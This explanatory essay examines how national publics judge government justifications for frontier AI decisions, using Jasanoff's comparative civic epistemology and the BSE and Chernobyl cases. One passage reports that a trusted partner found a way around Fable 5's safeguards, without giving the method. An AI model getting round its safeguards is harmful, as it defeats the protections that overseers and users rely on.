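# How national publics come to accept government justifications for frontier AI risk decisions

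## What governments ask the public to accept

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the summer of 2026, these included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. A few companies build such systems, but a failure could hurt people who never used them, so governments have begun to decide whether a given model may go on sale, who may use it and who checks it first. A risk decision is an official choice to permit, restrict, delay, inspect or leave alone the development or release of a technology. Its justification is the set of reasons the government gives for it in public.

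Much of the official worry so far concerns hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed Washington and helped change the position of a White House that had mostly left the industry alone. Few citizens could examine such a model or would know what to look for, so they have to judge the government's justification instead.

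### Kinds of risk decision

The United States supplies an example of every main kind of risk decision from 2026 alone.

The bluntest decision is whether to block or allow a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department, in a private letter, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5, or to Fable 5 (a version with extra safeguards for general use), without official permission. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than sort its users by nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The effects also spread to OpenAI. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that OpenAI, at the government's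 request, first offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved.

A government can also set a danger threshold, a level of ability above which a model gets extra scrutiny. President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability. The officials also had to decide what test result would make a model a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, understood the order to cover only models with a marked jump in hacking ability, not ordinary updates, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

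In an audit, outsiders do the checking. A legislature can require audits, or a government can rely on companies to agree to them. The American audits are by agreement. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies behind the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the year.

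Relying on voluntary promises is itself a risk decision. The June order lets companies choose whether to hand over their strongest models for government testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, and it rules out any compulsory licence. Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying a release.

Governments also ask the public to accept decisions not to slow AI development. Such a decision is as much a position on risk as banning a model, but it is easy to miss because nothing visibly happens. The White House called off the signing of an order, planned for May, after Trump worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. The order he eventually signed contains the phrase "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

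### The five claims in a justification

Whichever decision it defends, a complete justification makes five claims.

1. What could go wrong. This claim picks out the harms that count, and by omission the ones that don't. The American threshold measures hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous for some other reason could pass beneath it.
2. How likely that is. Testers can supply evidence here, and other experts can dispute it.
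3. How much risk is tolerable. No test settles this. It sets a chance of harm against a benefit, and people value both differently.
4. Who has the right to decide: a minister, a legislature, a regulator, a court, or the company itself.
5. What happens if the judgement proves wrong. A government may promise to withdraw the model, to compensate victims or to look again in six months. It may also promise nothing.

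People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Suppose a minister approves a new model for public release. She says that criminals might use it to break into hospital computers, but that her testers think this improbable; that the gain to medicine is worth the remaining risk; that the law gives her ministry the decision; and that she can have the model switched off within a day if trouble comes. Ilse, who runs the computers of a small hospital, agrees about the danger, which she knows better than the minister does. She thinks the testers underestimate the odds of an attack, but she would still take the risk for the sake of new drugs, and she accepts the ministry's right to decide. However, she doesn't believe the model could be switched off within a day, because nobody can switch off a stolen copy.

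Whether Ilse accepts the justification depends on how much that last point matters to her, so counting the claims she agrees with won't show whether she accepts it. If the minister had a convincing answer about stolen copies, Ilse might well accept the release while still thinking the testers were wrong. Her neighbour might agree with the minister on every point of fact and still reject the justification because he thinks parliament should have voted on the release.

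In a similar dispute over Fable 5, the government's public reason for suspending access was that a trusted partner had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger, calling the flaws minor and within reach of other public models. It also disputed the tolerable level of risk, arguing that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop essentially all new frontier releases. It conceded more on the right to decide, agreeing that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

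This account comes from an interested party, and the government has said little that can be compared with it. Anthropic said that the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) points out that neither side explained which technical changes had settled the matter. Citizens therefore had little more than the government's conclusion with which to judge the decision.

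Who decides can also change without any announcement. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI systems, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics quoted in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* fear that the centre's findings could now be changed or suppressed for political reasons. Others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

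### Acceptance, trust, support and resignation

Accepting an official justification means treating it as good enough to go along with, whether or not one likes the decision. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how states use science in public argument, argues in her essay collection *Science and Public Reason* that governments' efforts to appear legitimate depend on citizens accepting the forms of reasoning they use. A person may therefore object to how a government argues even when the conclusion would suit her. Jasanoff calls a society's habits of testing official claims its civic epistemology.

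Trust is a willingness to rely on an institution's judgement without checking it. It's a common route to acceptance and takes little effort, since somebody who trusts the testing office needn't examine each claim. Trust is still distinct from acceptance. An engineer who trusts no ministry may read the published test results and find the reasons sound, while somebody who generally trusts the ministry may think its reasons make no sense in a particular case.

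Support means wanting the policy. An investor in an AI company may welcome a release but find the minister's reasons for it unconvincing. Opinion polls often ask whether people favour a rule or a ban, which measures support but not what people think of the official reasons.

Resignation is hard to distinguish from acceptance, because a person who goes along only because objecting seems pointless looks much like one who agrees. In June, Anthropic complied with the directive on the day it arrived and said in the same statement that it disagreed. Most citizens make no such statement, so their compliance doesn't show whether they agree. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, observes that people consent to power from many motives, including self-interest, and that the powerful can use such consent to confirm their position before third parties. He still counts it as consent, because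 voting or signing an agreement creates a commitment whatever the motive. But someone who keeps using a chatbot, or doesn't write to her representative, has performed no such act, so a government that treats her silence as acceptance is guessing.

### Legitimacy as a belief and as a moral standard

Who has the right to decide is a question of legitimacy, a word writers use in two senses. *Critical Responsiveness*, an essay in political theory, opens with a question for each: why do people put up with others' power over them, and should they?

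The German sociologist Max Weber held that a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. They may believe so because the order is old, because they have faith in its rulers or because they trust its legality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber cared about this belief because he thought it produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does.

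Beetham calls Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". He argues that if legitimacy were only a matter of belief, the fall of Eastern Europe's communist regimes in 1989 could be put down to poor public relations. For Beetham, legitimacy depends on whether power can be justified in terms of what people already believe. The power must follow established rules, rulers and ruled must share beliefs that support those rules, and the ruled must have done something to express consent. In his British example, voters still believed in representation, but election results moved further and further from the votes cast. On his account, the electoral system's legitimacy weakened before people openly said so.

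Beetham was writing about whole systems of power, but his test can also identify weaknesses in a single decision without a poll. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the Fable 5 directive raised legal questions over whether export controls can regulate access to an AI model at all. Even its conformity to established rules was therefore in doubt. Officials also gave few reasons for the directive, which left it weak by the standards of anyone who expects them to explain their decisions.

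In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful. He credits this definition to Beetham, although Beetham's book argues against it. The definition is still more convenient for studying what publics believe, as long as one also considers Beetham's correction that people have grounds for their beliefs and can keep believing after those grounds no longer hold.

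Legitimacy as a moral standard is not just a matter of what people think. John Rawls asked whether a state's use of coercion is justified. Joseph Raz asked whether people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying an authority than by judging for themselves. A ministry with excellent testers might pass Raz's test on AI even if hardly anyone in the country believed it, while a popular ministry with poor testers would fail Raz's test but do well by Weber's.

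The public can likewise believe a justification that is wrong or doubt one that is correct. Citizens can't run the tests, so they judge by who is speaking, whether the procedure looks fair (the subject of research on procedural justice), and how the last official assurance turned out. None of these is closely tied to the facts about a model. Abiri makes a related argument about AI systems that themselves exercise power, by ranking speech or sorting applicants, and concludes that performing well doesn't guarantee that they will be recognized as legitimate. He argues that social media companies gave far more people access to an audience but still faced a crisis of legitimacy, because people questioned their right to set the rules.

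Events don't reliably correct the error either. If a reckless release has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, then nine times in ten nothing happens and the minister who allowed it seems to have judged well. When a ban does prevent a disaster, the minister responsible seems overcautious because there is no visible evidence of what the ban prevented.

### The deficit model

Officials who think they are right have long been able to attribute public disbelief to a lack of knowledge. Researchers call this explanation the deficit model. Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education* describes a version in which robust public support will follow once citizens know more about science and reason better about it.

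Nerlich (2017) traced the idea's history and found one of its earliest discussions in a 1988 article by Robin Millar and Brian Wynne. She also examined the Royal Society's 1985 report on public understanding of science, which other writers have read as assuming that knowledge leads to approval, and found no denigration of the public in it. Critics of the idea may have helped create its crude version.

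Most researchers gave up the deficit model because it predicts badly. According to Boston Review, the approach doesn't reliably deliver the wider acceptance it promises, despite concentrated efforts at science education. But Sturgis and Allum tested the model and its main rival together on quantitative data, and found that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes towards science, though in a more complicated way than the model allows. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) think that the critics were right about a prejudice common among experts but wrong to tie it to large surveys, as if anyone who measured public knowledge must believe that ignorance explains dissent.

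The five claims help explain why information persuades people less than its providers hope. Facts help people judge what could go wrong and how likely it is, but they help much less with deciding how much risk is tolerable or who has the right to decide. A person who objects on those grounds can learn everything the testers know and still object just as firmly. Knowledge can also cause doubt, as it did for Ilse, who knew more than the minister about hospital computers.

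*The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) examines why the deficit model persists in science communication despite the evidence against it. The model must appeal to officials partly because it places the fault with the public. A later version attributes public resistance to a lack of trust instead of a lack of knowledge, and focuses on restoring that trust. This can also assume that the fault lies with the public, when some people distrust an institution because of what they have seen it do.

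The public does lack information about frontier AI, but often because officials withhold it, and lessons in how AI works would not supply it. The American threshold test is classified. The White House finished its framework for voluntary model testing in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

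## How countries differ in testing official knowledge

Keeping a test secret may do a government little harm in one country and a good deal in another, because publics expect different things of official claims. In *Civic Epistemologies*, Jasanoff describes these expectations as specific to a culture, whose people have settled ideas about how the state should produce knowledge, test it and use it in decisions. She introduced the concept in *Designs on Nature* (2005), which compares how the United States, Britain and Germany regulated biotechnology.

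Officials share these habits with citizens. Jasanoff (2005), in *Restoring reason*, argues that rulers and ruled in a working political community share an understanding of what makes one claim more credible than another, and that an official explanation holds up when it meets those expectations. If she is right, a government could have sound evidence about a frontier model, explain it clearly and still fail to convince its public because it didn't present the evidence in the way they expect.

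### The same science in three countries

Countries with similar economies and political systems disagreed about dangerous chemicals, although many observers in the 1970s expected them to agree because their experts relied on the same science. According to *Epistemic Subsidiarity* (Jasanoff, 2013), researchers concluded in the 1980s that American regulators, who worked in an adversarial system, examined the evidence more closely than European regulators did and often acted sooner.

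*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) uses biotechnology for a wider comparison of the three countries, covering abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified (GM) crops.

By 2005 the United States, Britain and Germany all gave women fairly easy access to abortion in the early months of pregnancy, but for very different reasons. The US Supreme Court protected it as a constitutional liberty (a protection it withdrew in 2022). British law required two doctors to agree that the woman's health or her family's welfare justified it. When Parliament cut the time limit from 28 to 24 weeks in 1990, it followed a medical consensus and hardly discussed what an embryo is. Germany's Constitutional Court held that an embryo has full human dignity from the moment egg and sperm fuse. Abortion therefore remained a crime, with an exception to protect the mother's health if she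 had gone through counselling.

The countries differed much more over embryos outside the body. American fertility clinics largely decided for themselves which services to sell, and many advertised a choice of the baby's sex. Britain set up a licensing authority in 1990 and allowed research on embryos for about 14 days, until the first sign of a body plan appears. Germany banned surrogacy and let doctors create no more embryos than they would implant, three at most, so that there would be no spare embryos. In 2002 its parliament allowed scientists to import stem cells made abroad before a fixed date, which let Germans use the cells without having caused an embryo's destruction.

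GM crops don't seem to fit this order. In 2000, about five years after companies began selling them, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's GM acreage, while Britain was the most reluctant of the three countries, despite its relaxed approach to embryos. American officials had decided in 1986 that genetic modification merely extended older breeding methods and that agencies could check the products under existing laws. British officials took much the same approach at first. Then in 1996 the government's assurances about mad cow disease collapsed, and shoppers turned away from GM food as well. After holding a national debate called *GM Nation?*, the government approved one variety of maize and refused two other crops. Germany passed a law in 2004 that set up a public register of GM fields and made growers pay neighbours whose crops they contaminated.

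Despite the reversal, Jasanoff sees a pattern. Americans tend to let companies try things and leave complaints to the courts. In Britain, an expert body decides case by case within a legal framework. Germans want parliament to settle the rules before anyone starts. She had earlier contrasted the countries by what each believed it was regulating: products in the United States, a novel process in Britain, and a joint programme of science, technology and the state in Germany.

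She rejects two popular explanations of European resistance to GM crops, protectionism and ignorance. European governments often supported GM imports and met opposition from their own citizens. She also finds no good evidence that Europeans knew less than Americans. Surveys from around 2000 found that most American consumers didn't know how common GM ingredients were in their food.

That finding is also a problem for Jasanoff's account. People who don't know they are eating modified maize haven't accepted a reason for selling it. Americans may have been calm about GM food because officials had kept the subject quiet, in which case their calm is weak evidence of which reasons they find convincing.

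### Six ways in which the countries differ

Jasanoff breaks civic epistemology into several dimensions. They are easy to see in official inquiries after a disaster, because the government then has to explain itself to an angry and attentive public.

Countries differ in how they establish public facts. Americans expect rival interests to bring their own evidence and argue over it. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 drew its authority from having members of both parties, who negotiated a unanimous report. The British give more weight to individuals with a reputation for public service, such as the senior judge who led their inquiry into mad cow disease. In Germany, the major organised interests negotiate the facts among themselves.

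Countries also hold officials accountable in different ways. In the United States, officials are distrusted by default, and people who think an official has erred can sue. Jasanoff connects this with American officials' preference for numerical risk assessment, presumably because a number is easier to defend before a judge than an opinion. Britain relies more on relationships of trust, and on Parliament and the ministries. Its mad cow inquiry criticised institutions but refused to vilify officials who had made honest mistakes. Germans look to the legislature for clear standards that leave no gap in the state's duty to protect them.

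Americans are often convinced by something that visibly works. After the 2001 attacks, ideas such as biometric passports and better baggage screening won wide support. British officials prefer evidence that anyone with common sense can recognise, and they wouldn't estimate a maximum number of human cases of mad cow disease until they had several years of data. German advisers try to make their reasoning *nachvollziehbar*, meaning that another person can retrace the steps.

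The United States, Britain and Germany all want objective advice, but they pursue it in different ways. American procedures try to remove every interest and leave pure analysis, which Jasanoff calls a "view from nowhere", after the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Britain and Germany both aim for a "view from everywhere", which in Britain means facts that everybody can see and agree on, and in Germany means a position reached with every relevant group taking part.

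Countries therefore also differ in what makes someone an expert. American experts need technical qualifications and command of a formal method. British experts need experience and a record of good judgement on the public's behalf, while German experts often speak with the authority of the institution they represent.

In *Designs on Nature*, Jasanoff also rates American expert bodies as transparent and German ones as non-transparent, with British practice varying from case to case. Openness probably matters most where people start from distrust. A German committee can meet in private and lose less public trust if citizens believe that one of its members represents them.

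The table puts her findings for the three countries side by side.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making public knowledge | Rival interests contest the evidence | People with a record of public service establish it | Major organised interests negotiate it |
| Holding officials to account | Distrust, enforced through courts | Trust, through Parliament and ministries | Clear duties set by the legislature |
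| Demonstrating a claim | A device or policy that visibly works | Evidence that common sense can recognise | Reasoning that others can retrace |
| Being objective | Analysis free of any interest | Facts that everyone can see | Agreement among all relevant groups |
| Being an expert | Qualifications and formal methods | Experience and service | Authority to represent an institution |
| Visibility of expert bodies | Open | Varies | Mostly closed |

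### The three-body problem

When a government cites expert advice, people can doubt the knowledge itself, the person who vouches for it, or the committee that passed it on. Jasanoff calls this the three-body problem of expertise. Each needs its own claim to legitimacy, and countries set different standards for each.

British, German and American audiences could object to the same test of a frontier model for different reasons, none of which better measurements would address. Suppose a government's testers make excellent measurements and find a new model too weak to break into hospital networks. If the head of the team came straight from the company that built the model, that would trouble a British audience in particular, since it looks for a record of disinterested service. If a respected former civil servant replaced her, a German audience might still object that nobody on the advisory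 committee represents hospitals. An American critic might set aside both points and ask why the testing method is secret.

Publics want more say in some technical questions than in others. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* reports Jasanoff's view that people may leave the discovery of a new particle to physicists but ask for wider involvement and longer deliberation over questions such as how to treat infectious diseases. She suggests asking who posed the experts' questions, what authority the experts have to speak and who can criticise them. Frontier AI is a difficult case because its testing is nearly as esoteric as particle physics, but its consequences could affect anyone.

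### Living with different ways of reasoning

Countries that disagree about a risk can end up disagreeing about whose way of reasoning should count. Jasanoff proposes handling this through epistemic subsidiarity. Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest workable level of government should make a decision, to protect local values. She extends it from what a country decides to how it reasons, and thinks national habits of public reasoning deserve the same protection as a country's choice of voting system. She describes three ways to arrange epistemic subsidiarity.

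Under coexistence, countries keep their own practices and agree only not to undermine each other's choices. The European Union tried this with GM and non-GM farming, but bees carried pollen across the boundaries, and organic beekeepers could no longer guarantee that their honey was GM-free.

Cosmopolitanism is more demanding because it requires countries to try to understand the reasoning behind each other's decisions and respect it where it does no harm to their own legitimate aims. In 2003 Jasanoff and several colleagues urged the World Trade Organization to take this approach to the American–European dispute over GM products. They wanted it to check only that each side had deliberated adequately, without imposing one method of risk assessment on both, but the dispute panel was not persuaded.

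Constitutionalism would subject national differences to shared principles about the authority of science in government. Jasanoff considers it the most demanding arrangement, partly because few countries have spelled out their own principles.

Coexistence looks harder for AI than for maize. A German law can keep a model off the German market, but a criminal abroad can still use it against a German hospital. Countries would therefore need to agree on some limits, even if they reached them by different reasoning. Some national habits may also not deserve protection. The mad cow inquiry found that the British agriculture ministry's established culture of secrecy had delayed warnings about the risk. Jasanoff limits her principle to "legitimate" preferences, but somebody would still have to judge which ones qualify.

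### What the account predicts for AI

Jasanoff's comparison implies that the American, British and German governments should defend approval of the same model in different ways. An American official should publish the test method and scores, let hostile experts challenge them, and expect to defend the result in court. Britain should choose a spokesman with long public service, who could show members of Parliament what the model did and failed to do in a test attack on a dummy hospital network. A German minister should point to a statute that defines unacceptable danger, and to a committee on which hospitals, unions, companies and consumer groups worked through the reasoning together.

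Classified tests are likely to be least accepted in the United States, and voluntary promises by companies in Germany, where people want the law to leave no gaps. British audiences are likely to react badly to an adviser who has ignored something that seems obvious to everyone else, however good her credentials.

These forecasts extend Jasanoff's work and are not her own. An experiment could test them. Researchers would describe one release decision to people in two countries and vary only the justification, choosing at random who reads which version. Write A(US, test) for the share of Americans who accept the release when officials cite published test results, and A(US, law) for the share who accept it when officials cite a statute with clear standards. Define the German shares in the same way. The account then predicts:

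A(US, test) − A(US, law) > A(Germany, test) − A(Germany, law)

Subtracting the acceptance rate for one justification from the rate for the other within each country removes any general difference in how readily people accept official decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of Americans accept a decision justified by test results and 45% accept it when it is justified by the statute, while the German figures are 50% and 55%. The gaps are 15 points and minus 5, which would fit Jasanoff's account. If the German figures were 40% and 25%, the gap would be 15 points in both countries. Germans would be harder to convince overall but would weigh the two justifications as Americans do, which would count against the account. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a decision to block the model, in case people are responding to the outcome rather than the justification.

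Jasanoff could reply that she studies how institutions and publics reason together, which surveys of individuals may not reveal. A fair test would then also follow real disputes. If her account is right, after a serious AI failure Americans would go to court or demand a balanced commission, the British would want an inquiry led by a trusted figure, and Germans would press for a tighter law. If published scores from an unknown contractor calmed all three publics equally well, that would be strong evidence against her account.

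### Three principles for making AI rules recognisable

Abiri applies civic epistemology directly to AI. He focuses mainly on the power of AI systems, but the three principles he proposes also suit a government explaining a risk decision.

Integration means having important rules made by institutions that people already regard as entitled to make them, such as legislatures and regulators. Better procedures can't replace this. Abiri thinks Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions, may make moderation less arbitrary but can't give Meta that entitlement.

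He takes the principle of familiarity from Jasanoff, under which officials should keep their vocabulary stable and give their reasons in forms the local public already knows how to read. He suggests plain-language rulebooks, dated records of every change, and short explanations of why a rule changed. He warns that publishing more can backfire if it exposes a failing without any sign that someone will fix it.

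People need a way to challenge a decision, an impartial reviewer with access to the evidence, a published deadline, and a remedy if they win. If appeals never change outcomes, people conclude that the procedure is only for show.

The advice on familiarity may be less tailored to each country than the principle requires. Rulebooks and change records suit people who judge an authority by its documents, but they would be less useful to the British public as Jasanoff describes it, which also wants to know who is vouching for the decision. Contestation, by contrast, draws on psychological research into fair treatment, which makes no particular allowance for nationality. Abiri insists that countries must adapt the forms to their own institutions, but someone would still have to work out how to do this in each country.

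### How governments frame the AI problem

A public can test only the reasons its government offers, and governments disagree about what problem AI poses. In *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) examined policy papers, draft rules and official statements from the United States, the EU and China, mostly from 2020 to early 2025, and asked what problem each policy assumed.

American policy is based on the idea of an innovation gap, in which burdensome rules hold the country back. Mark and Morison trace this idea to the Clinton administration's 1997 principles for internet commerce, which said that the private sector should lead. They also see continuity between recent presidents whose policies seem far apart. Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to guard against discrimination and other risks in their own use of AI, and Trump revoked the order. But even under Biden, most of what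 the federal government asked of companies was voluntary.

The EU's documents describe a trust deficit, in which people won't adopt AI unless the law protects their rights. On this view, growth depends on regulating first. This fits the EU's precautionary principle, which allows officials to act against a possible harm before the science is settled. For China, Mark and Morison identify a "stability risk", which they link to state control.

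These framings affect which of the five claims in a justification a government must work hardest to support. An American official who fears falling behind must persuade people that the remaining risk is worth bearing. A European official has already promised protection and must show that it works. Chinese officials would have to show that the authorities have the technology under control.

Mark and Morison also argue that all three have softened their approach since 2024 and now favour innovation over precaution. This shared shift does not necessarily mean that national differences have faded, since in the abortion case three countries reached similar rules for reasons that had little in common. A more serious limit is that Mark and Morison studied what governments wrote, chiefly about automated decisions in public services, and not whether citizens found it convincing.

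### Objections and replies

Jasanoff accepts much of the objection to generalizing about how "the British" or "the Germans" reason. She says civic epistemology is not a seamless way of knowing that everyone in a country shares, and her own American case includes a prominent dissenter, Richard Posner, a federal judge and free-market thinker. The September 11 commission wanted a single director to pull all intelligence together, and Posner replied that no central office could absorb so much information. They disagreed about whether the state can know things on its citizens' behalf at all.

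If a country contains several ways of reasoning, its institutions are probably what make one of them national. An American who distrusts numerical risk assessment still has to engage with it in court, because judges and agencies use it. Explained this way, the account still applies to public disputes that go through official channels, but it is less useful for predicting what people will privately think when they hear a minister on the news.

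A harder problem is that Jasanoff's account may fit any outcome. Americans were more cautious than Europeans about chemicals and nuclear power in the 1970s but less cautious about GM crops in the 1990s, and a stable political culture can't by itself explain both. Jasanoff would reply that a country's way of turning knowledge into decisions stays stable and can produce either strict or lenient results. That is reasonable if she and her readers then stop treating a lenient result as evidence for the account.

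Jasanoff describes the United States as a country that welcomes experiments and leaves them to the market. President George W. Bush's policy on embryonic stem cells hardly fit that description. He restricted federal funding for the research in 2001, and in May 2005 he threatened to veto a bill to loosen the limits, which the House passed anyway a few days later by 238 votes to 194. Jasanoff denies that the policy was an anomaly. She argues that Bush was selling "life" to religious voters as a political commodity, so the policy was still a product of the market. She may be right about his motives, but if the market can explain both freedom for researchers and restrictions on them, it would have explained any policy Bush chose.

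One defence is that the concept was meant to explain, not to forecast. STEPS Centre's *SCIENCE, KNOWLEDGE, POWER & POLITICS*, a report on one of Jasanoff's seminars, presents it as a possible "explanatory resource", and Jasanoff says there that it helps her understand why countries set different priorities. Historians routinely explain events without predicting them. But a minister who wants to know which justification will persuade people next month could rely on the concept only after researchers had written down its predictions in advance and checked them.

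Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulatory diversity*, a review of *Designs on Nature*, observes that policymakers in every jurisdiction tried to claim the authority of science for whatever course they had chosen. Comparison therefore rules out the bare appeal to science as an explanation for the differences between countries. Jasanoff's dimensions describe what an official has to do before people agree that science is on her side.

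Another weakness is that three rich Western democracies are a poor sample of the world. Jasanoff acknowledged in 2005 that most comparisons had been of Western countries, and she added India. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal and immediately killed up to 3,500 people, by the estimates she gives. Victims rejected the government's counts of the injured, citing their own experience and the observations of community clinics. A $470 million settlement in 1989 ended the main legal case, but the dispute continued. Some years later three activists went on hunger strike in Delhi and persuaded the government that survivors could still sue the plant's new owner over pollution. Jasanoff concludes that their suffering gave them a moral claim that no expert report could override.

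In this account, India is distinct because social movements contest public knowledge and experts speak for their side. But the description rests on a single, badly handled disaster, and a well-run Indian inquiry might have produced a different picture.

Evidence from China suggests that people in different countries judge authority by some of the same tests. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which Chinese respondents saw policies as more legitimate when the state acted through proper legal forms. This was true even of online censorship, and despite the lack of independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and treated respectfully, had a larger effect than legal form. The same signs matter in American research on procedural justice. National habits may therefore affect how an authority shows that it is fair more than whether people care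 about fairness.

Partisan division is probably the most damaging problem for the idea that Americans share one way of testing official claims, since members of each party may believe different officials. *No funeral bells* (Jasanoff and Simmet, 2017) rejects the view that the country has fallen from an age of truth into a "post-truth" one, calling it bad history because knowledge and values have always developed together in politics. Jasanoff, in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, adds that insisting on the superior authority of science won't restore trust, since experts have to earn credibility in ways their society recognises.

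Americans who disagreed about masks during the pandemic took the dispute to court, and in April 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the mask mandate for airports and public transport. Democrats and Republicans may share a habit of challenging officials in court even when they disagree about whether to believe them, but that habit doesn't give a government a justification that both parties will accept. An experiment on American attitudes to AI would therefore have to vary the president's party as well as the reasons given for a decision. If party made the larger difference, the nation would be the wrong unit for studying whether people accept official justifications.

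## How earlier risk decisions won or lost acceptance

In April 1990 the British House of Commons voted to allow research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, a limit that held for more than three decades. A month later the agriculture minister assured the public that British beef was safe, an assurance the government had to retract in 1996. The same public heard both justifications from the same government, so neither nationality nor party explains why only the first lasted. How officials argued, and what they let people check or refuse, may explain more.

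### Mad cow disease

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. Nobody knew whether people could catch it by eating beef. There was some hope that they couldn't, because scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, had never seemed to harm anyone who ate mutton. In February 1989 a committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised that the risk to humans appeared remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Ministers cited the reassurance for years and mostly left out the warning.

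The government did take precautions, including a ban in November 1989 on the use of cattle brain, spinal cord and several other organs in human food. In May 1990 a pet cat died of a disease similar to BSE, which raised the possibility that BSE could cross between species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras.

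"Beef is safe" could mean that BSE didn't infect people, or that slaughterhouses were removing the dangerous parts. Officials had much better grounds for the second claim than for the first. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), some of their statements didn't mention that safety depended on the precautions, and so gave the impression that the disease could not reach humans. This omission lacked candour, and it also risked weakening the precautions, since a slaughterman who thinks the disease harmless has little reason to cut carefully. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses.

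On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. The European Union banned British beef exports a week later. Britain slaughtered more than four million cattle to contain BSE, and 178 people died of the human disease (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

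The government that took office in 1997 appointed a judge, Lord Phillips, to investigate what had gone wrong. His three-member inquiry cost £27 million and produced a 16-volume report, according to the London Review of Books. He concluded that ministers had not deliberately lied. They had let the public see the growing evidence that BSE didn't behave like scrapie, but they never said this made human infection look more likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reported that the inquiry blamed a wish to prevent panic and protect exports, and called the policy "sedation".

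Officials had also reassured themselves. The Independent quoted the inquiry's finding that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", even when they could see objectively that the risk was there. This is a problem for any government that relies on its officials' sincerity, because officials who privately think a risk is negligible will see little harm in dropping the qualifications. Phillips recommended that advisory committees stop watering down their assessments for fear of causing alarm.

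Of the five claims in a justification, the one about likelihood turned out to be wrong, and ministers barely made the one about what would happen in case of error. They had told people that beef was safe without saying what they would do if it wasn't. The government announced a compensation fund for victims only in October 2000, on the day the inquiry's report came out.

The Food Standards Agency had opened that April, so the inquiry did not lead to its creation. The agriculture ministry had both promoted farming and policed food. Parliament made the new agency responsible for food safety but not for promoting farming, and let it publish its advice to ministers. Its board meets in public. The government abolished the ministry in 2001. That September it published its response to Phillips, which included a chapter on openness, risk and uncertainty, as a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard,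 2001). Jasanoff also links the crisis to later calls for public involvement in technical decisions.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The agriculture ministry had lost the confidence of a smaller group of people before most Britons had heard of BSE. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, Wales and Scotland. The government said there was no risk to health. On 13 May, according to Nisbet, the ministry found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). It waited until 20 June to ban the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and said the ban would last three weeks.

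The arithmetic behind the three weeks was reasonable, but it assumed the grass would soon be clean. A lamb excretes about half its caesium every 12 days, so after *t* days on clean grass it retains a fraction (1/2)^(*t*/12) of its original caesium. After 21 days this is about 30%, which would bring a lamb from 1,500 becquerels per kilogram down to about 450. Scientists expected clean grass because they had studied lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plant roots take up little of it. The fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing from the soil to the grass and from the grass to the lambs. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms by Nisbet's count, roughly twice the number other accounts give.

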